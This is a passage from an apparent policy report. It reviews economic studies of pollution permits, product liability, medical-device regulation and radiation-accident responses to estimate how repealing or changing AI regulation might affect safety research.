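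Suppose a plant would emit 10,000 tons a year without a scrubber, and a new design raises the share removed from 90 to 95 percent, cutting emissions from 1,000 tons to 500. Under the old rule, the plant would gain nothing from the improvement. With permits at $100 a ton, close to the actual price for part of the 1990s, it would gain $50,000 a year. The plant would benefit from a scrubber that is cheaper to run under either policy.

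Popp (2001) tested this reasoning in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* by linking patents to the performance of 180 scrubbers. The last column of the table gives estimates of how much one year's patents improved new scrubbers four years later.

| Period | Patents per year | Increase in the share of sulphur dioxide removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1972–1978 | 75 | 0.03 percentage points |
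| 1979–1991 | 71 | 0.02 percentage points |
| 1992–1997 | 66 | 1.58 percentage points |

An average scrubber patent from before 1990 saved a plant about $4,100 a year in running costs four years after it was granted, compared with $6,400 for a patent from the 1990s. But the earlier inventions only made scrubbers cheaper and did not help them remove more pollution.

Only 26 of the scrubbers date from the 1990s, which limits how much can be concluded from the result. By then plants could also meet the law by burning low-sulphur coal, so those that still bought scrubbers may have been the ones that most wanted high performance. Congress also replaced a fixed requirement with a price on pollution rather than simply deregulating. Repeal alone would have removed the reward for both kinds of improvement.

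The number of patents fell slightly while their effect on pollution grew at least roughly fiftyfold. Counts of AI safety papers could be misleading in the same way. A rule that requires a particular test gives developers a reason to make that test cheaper, but not to find dangers the test misses. Developers may also fear that a better method will become the new legal minimum, as could happen under the EU code. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

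### Moderate and very high liability

Liability works more like a permit price than like the scrubber rule, because a company saves money however it prevents harm. *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (Viscusi 2012) summarises two studies by Viscusi and Michael J. Moore. In the 1993 study, they compared liability insurance costs with research spending at large American manufacturers in the 1980s. Low and moderate liability was associated with more product research, and very high liability with less. At the average level of liability, research spending relative to sales was about 15 percent higher.

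Cause and effect may run the other way, since companies that do more research launch more novel products, which Viscusi thinks courts treat especially harshly. He acknowledges that causality is difficult to determine. He is also sceptical of product liability in general, and cites a study associating limits on lawsuits with 24,000 fewer accidental deaths over two decades. We can't tell from the number of deaths whether companies did more or less safety research.

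In Viscusi and Moore's results, the effect of liability on research depends on how large the liability is relative to sales. A leading AI developer could pay a $100 million award that would put a start-up out of business, so the same lawsuits might encourage research at the large developer and end it at the start-up.

### Damage caps and medical implants

Two studies of medical devices reach opposite conclusions about liability, for reasons that are relevant to AI. The first, *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016), compared medical-device patents from 1985 to 2005 in American states with and without caps on what patients can win for pain and suffering. Caps were associated with about 14 percent fewer patents, and most of the drop came after five years.

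The caps mainly protected doctors, who do not usually make devices. But a doctor who fears a lawsuit has a reason to buy equipment that prevents injuries, and a cap weakens that reason. The results support this explanation. The effect was largest in fields such as surgery and orthopaedics, where patients often sue, and negligible in dentistry and optics. Patents for non-medical measuring instruments did not change. The main weakness for this report's question is that Galasso and Luo counted all medical-device patents and could not separate safety inventions from the rest.

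The same mechanism could operate in AI, where limiting a hospital's liability for a chatbot's mistakes could reduce safety research at the developer.

The second study, Galasso and Luo's *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, shows how liability can stop research. In 1990 Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt, and its patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants. Large suppliers then began to withdraw from the implant business. The study reproduces a January 1993 letter in which DuPont wrote to customers about the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of dealing with implant manufacturers.

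Galasso and Luo (2019) compared implant patents with patents for other medical devices before and after the bankruptcy. They left out jaw and breast implants, the products at the centre of the lawsuits. Patents for the remaining implants fell by 36 percent relative to those for other devices. American companies also lost ground to foreign ones, which could buy from foreign suppliers. DuPont's polymer research did not decline, because implants were a tiny part of its market.

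In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from this liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patents gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo call this part of their analysis illustrative, but it is some of the best evidence that removing a legal burden can restore research.

The developer of a general-purpose AI model is in a similar position to DuPont. If it faced unlimited liability for every medical product built on its model, it might refuse to serve medical companies, and their research would suffer. But the study counts new implants of every kind and does not show that research on making them safer fell or recovered. The exemption also left implant makers liable, so they still had a reason to prevent injuries.

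Lawsuits may affect products and research differently. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that leading device companies introduced fewer new products after lawsuits, but their patenting did not slow. A fall in AI model releases after a lawsuit would therefore be weak evidence that research had fallen.

### Safety patents after radiation accidents

Most of these studies count research in general, but *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) counts safety research directly. *Managing Medical Device Liability Through Innovation* (2023) uses the term "risk-mitigating technologies" for inventions that make accidents rarer or less harmful, such as syringes with retractable needles.

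In October 2009 a Los Angeles medical centre disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT scans. This and similar cases received heavy news coverage. Patents for radiation protection, dose control and fault detection then more than doubled relative to patents for other features of radiation-based scanners, although liability rules had not changed.

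Companies not involved in the accidents also responded. Some of the new features were simple alerts, which the industry association wrote into its standards. Others required a long-shelved method of constructing images that was slower and less sharp but allowed much lower doses. Hospitals and clinics became more likely to replace or upgrade their CT scanners, which gave manufacturers a commercial reason to develop the features.

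The publicity may also have reduced research on the other features, which would exaggerate the difference, but the increase remained when Galasso and Luo used other comparison groups. Manufacturers may also have expected new rules, since Congress held hearings. Still, like the responses of Uber and OpenAI to their own accidents, the case suggests that companies can increase safety work without a new law. Hospitals, however, knew which danger they wanted to avoid and could buy a scanner that reduced it, while AI customers would find it much harder to judge which model is less likely to deceive its users.

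### Medical devices that regulators deregulated

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes. Class III devices need the strictest review, Class II devices need a lighter one, and most Class I devices need none. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) studied what happened when the FDA moved established device types to a lower class. It compared them with similar devices that stayed in the same class, using patents from 1976 to 2019 and reports of injuries.

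The move of some devices from Class III to Class II is close to a test of the freed-resources claim. In a survey of mostly young companies, approval cost an average of $75 million in Class III and $24 million in Class II. The move left manufacturers' protection against lawsuits largely in place. Patents for the 12 device types that moved more than doubled, and the smallest companies increased their patenting most, which fits the prediction that lower costs help companies that are short of money. But patents that mention safety did not reliably become more common, and hospitalisations may have risen.

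The move from Class II to Class I had a different result. The chance that a device type had at least one patent emphasising safety in a given year roughly doubled, and hospitalisations fell by 61 to 71 percent compared with what Rogers would otherwise have expected. In the 1990s, courts often treated FDA clearance as a defence against lawsuits, and manufacturers lost that defence when they no longer needed clearance.

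Rogers attributes these gains to liability. Safety patents increased more at large companies, which have more to lose in court, than at small ones, which can avoid paying part of a large award by going bankrupt. In 2015 the FDA deregulated another group of devices whose makers had no such legal defence to lose, and safety did not improve.

Rogers's measure of safety research is flawed because it records only whether at least one patent mentions safety, which becomes more likely as the total number of patents grows. He estimates that this move raised patenting by 62 percent, although the increase is not statistically significant in his preferred comparison. If the chance of at least one safety patent was 10 percent beforehand, 62 percent more patents would raise it to about 16 percent even if inventors' priorities stayed the same. Growth in patenting alone could therefore explain more than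 half of a doubling in that chance. Rogers reports that the result holds under other ways of identifying safety patents, but the share of patents that concern safety would be a better test of companies' priorities.

Fiedler, a health economist at the Brookings Institution, responded to an earlier draft in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, pointing out that the FDA's database began including new kinds of injury report between 1991 and 1996. Many of the moves to Class I came soon afterwards, so the earlier injury figures may be a poor baseline. Fiedler also asked why the FDA had put the devices in different classes if they were so well matched.

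The two moves suggest that the effect of repealing AI regulation depends on which legal duties remain. A law that ended reporting and testing duties but left developers open to lawsuits would be more like the move to Class I. If the law also blocked those lawsuits, Rogers's explanation for the increase in safety research would not apply.

### Which policies rewarded safer methods

| Policy or event | What it rewarded | Change in research | Did the study measure safety or pollution control separately? |
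|---|---|---|---|
| Higher pollution-control costs | Cheaper compliance | Slightly more spending, no detectable change in patents | No |
| Rule requiring 90 percent scrubbers | Cheaper scrubbers | Lower running costs, almost no effect on pollution | Yes |
| Tradable sulphur permits | Cheaper and cleaner scrubbers | Slightly fewer patents, much more effect on pollution | Yes |
| Caps on damages against doctors | Less demand for devices that prevent lawsuits | 14 percent fewer patents | No |
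| Lawsuits against implant suppliers | Leaving the market | 36 percent fewer implant patents | No |
| Publicised radiation accidents | Lower doses | Safety patents more than doubled | Yes |
| Easier approval with legal protection kept | Faster and cheaper launches | Patents more than doubled, no reliable change in safety patents | Yes |
| No approval and less legal protection | Avoiding lawsuits | Chance of a safety patent roughly doubled | Yes |

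Research on safer or cleaner methods increased where a company could profit from exceeding the minimum. Strict rules, permit prices, worried customers and the threat of lawsuits can all create that opportunity. The implant case shows that the threat of lawsuits does not always do so. Suppliers could not predict their liability costs or do much to reduce them, since they did not design the implants, so leaving the market was safer than investing in better products.

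### New research or displaced research

A rule may increase research on one subject by drawing researchers away from another. Jaffe and Palmer could not tell whether the extra research in their data was new or diverted from other projects. They note that the supply of researchers is hard to expand quickly, so an increase in heavily regulated industries may reduce research elsewhere. Galasso and Luo checked for a similar shift in the implant study and concluded that companies had moved little of their research to other devices, so most of the fall in implant research was a net loss.

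The effect on AI safety research depends on where the researchers come from. Suppose a new law leads companies to hire 100 safety researchers. If 50 come from safety groups at universities and non-profits, 30 from the companies' own capability teams and 20 from other fields, the companies gain 100 safety researchers but the field gains only 50. After repeal, the field would likewise lose fewer safety researchers than the companies lost if some of the 100 returned to safety work elsewhere.

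Displacement can also happen inside a safety team, if required tests take up time that researchers would have spent on open-ended questions.

### Applying the estimates to AI companies

These numbers do not apply to AI developers. By Jaffe and Palmer's formula, doubling compliance costs would raise research spending by 11 percent. A developer with a $5 billion research budget would therefore spend another $550 million on research if its compliance costs rose from $10 million to $20 million. The formula describes industries in which pollution control was a substantial expense, and it cannot sensibly be applied to a company whose compliance costs are negligible.

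The age of the technology matters even more. Rogers found that older types of device fared better after deregulation, because manufacturers and regulators already knew how they failed. He estimated no expected change in the severity of reported problems for types that had been on the market about 30 years if they moved to Class II, or 63 years if they moved to Class I. Younger types tended to become less safe. The most capable AI models are often only months old, and researchers are still discovering how they fail.

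AI development is also concentrated in too few companies for the kind of comparisons these studies made. Popp studied 180 scrubbers and Rogers studied thousands of device types, while the AI Safety Index covers nine companies. The effects of damage caps and of the exemption for implant suppliers took about five years to appear. American AI policy has changed direction several times in less time than that, and the leading developers have grown many times over.

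In a study of air-pollution patents, Popp found that inventors responded to their own country's rules and not to foreign ones, although American inventors built on earlier foreign work. AI developers, however, sell the same model around the world, so repealing an American rule may change little if the EU's AI Act still requires the same work.

None of these studies covers data-protection or cybersecurity laws, which would be a closer match to AI regulation. Software companies change their products as often as AI developers do, and customers can rarely see how well a company protects their data. It is also easy to distinguish privacy research, such as methods for analysing medical records without revealing any patient's identity, from compliance work such as cookie notices. Because privacy laws apply to thousands of companies, researchers could compare those just above and just below a law's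 size threshold. They could count each group's papers and patents on privacy methods for several years before and after the law took effect.
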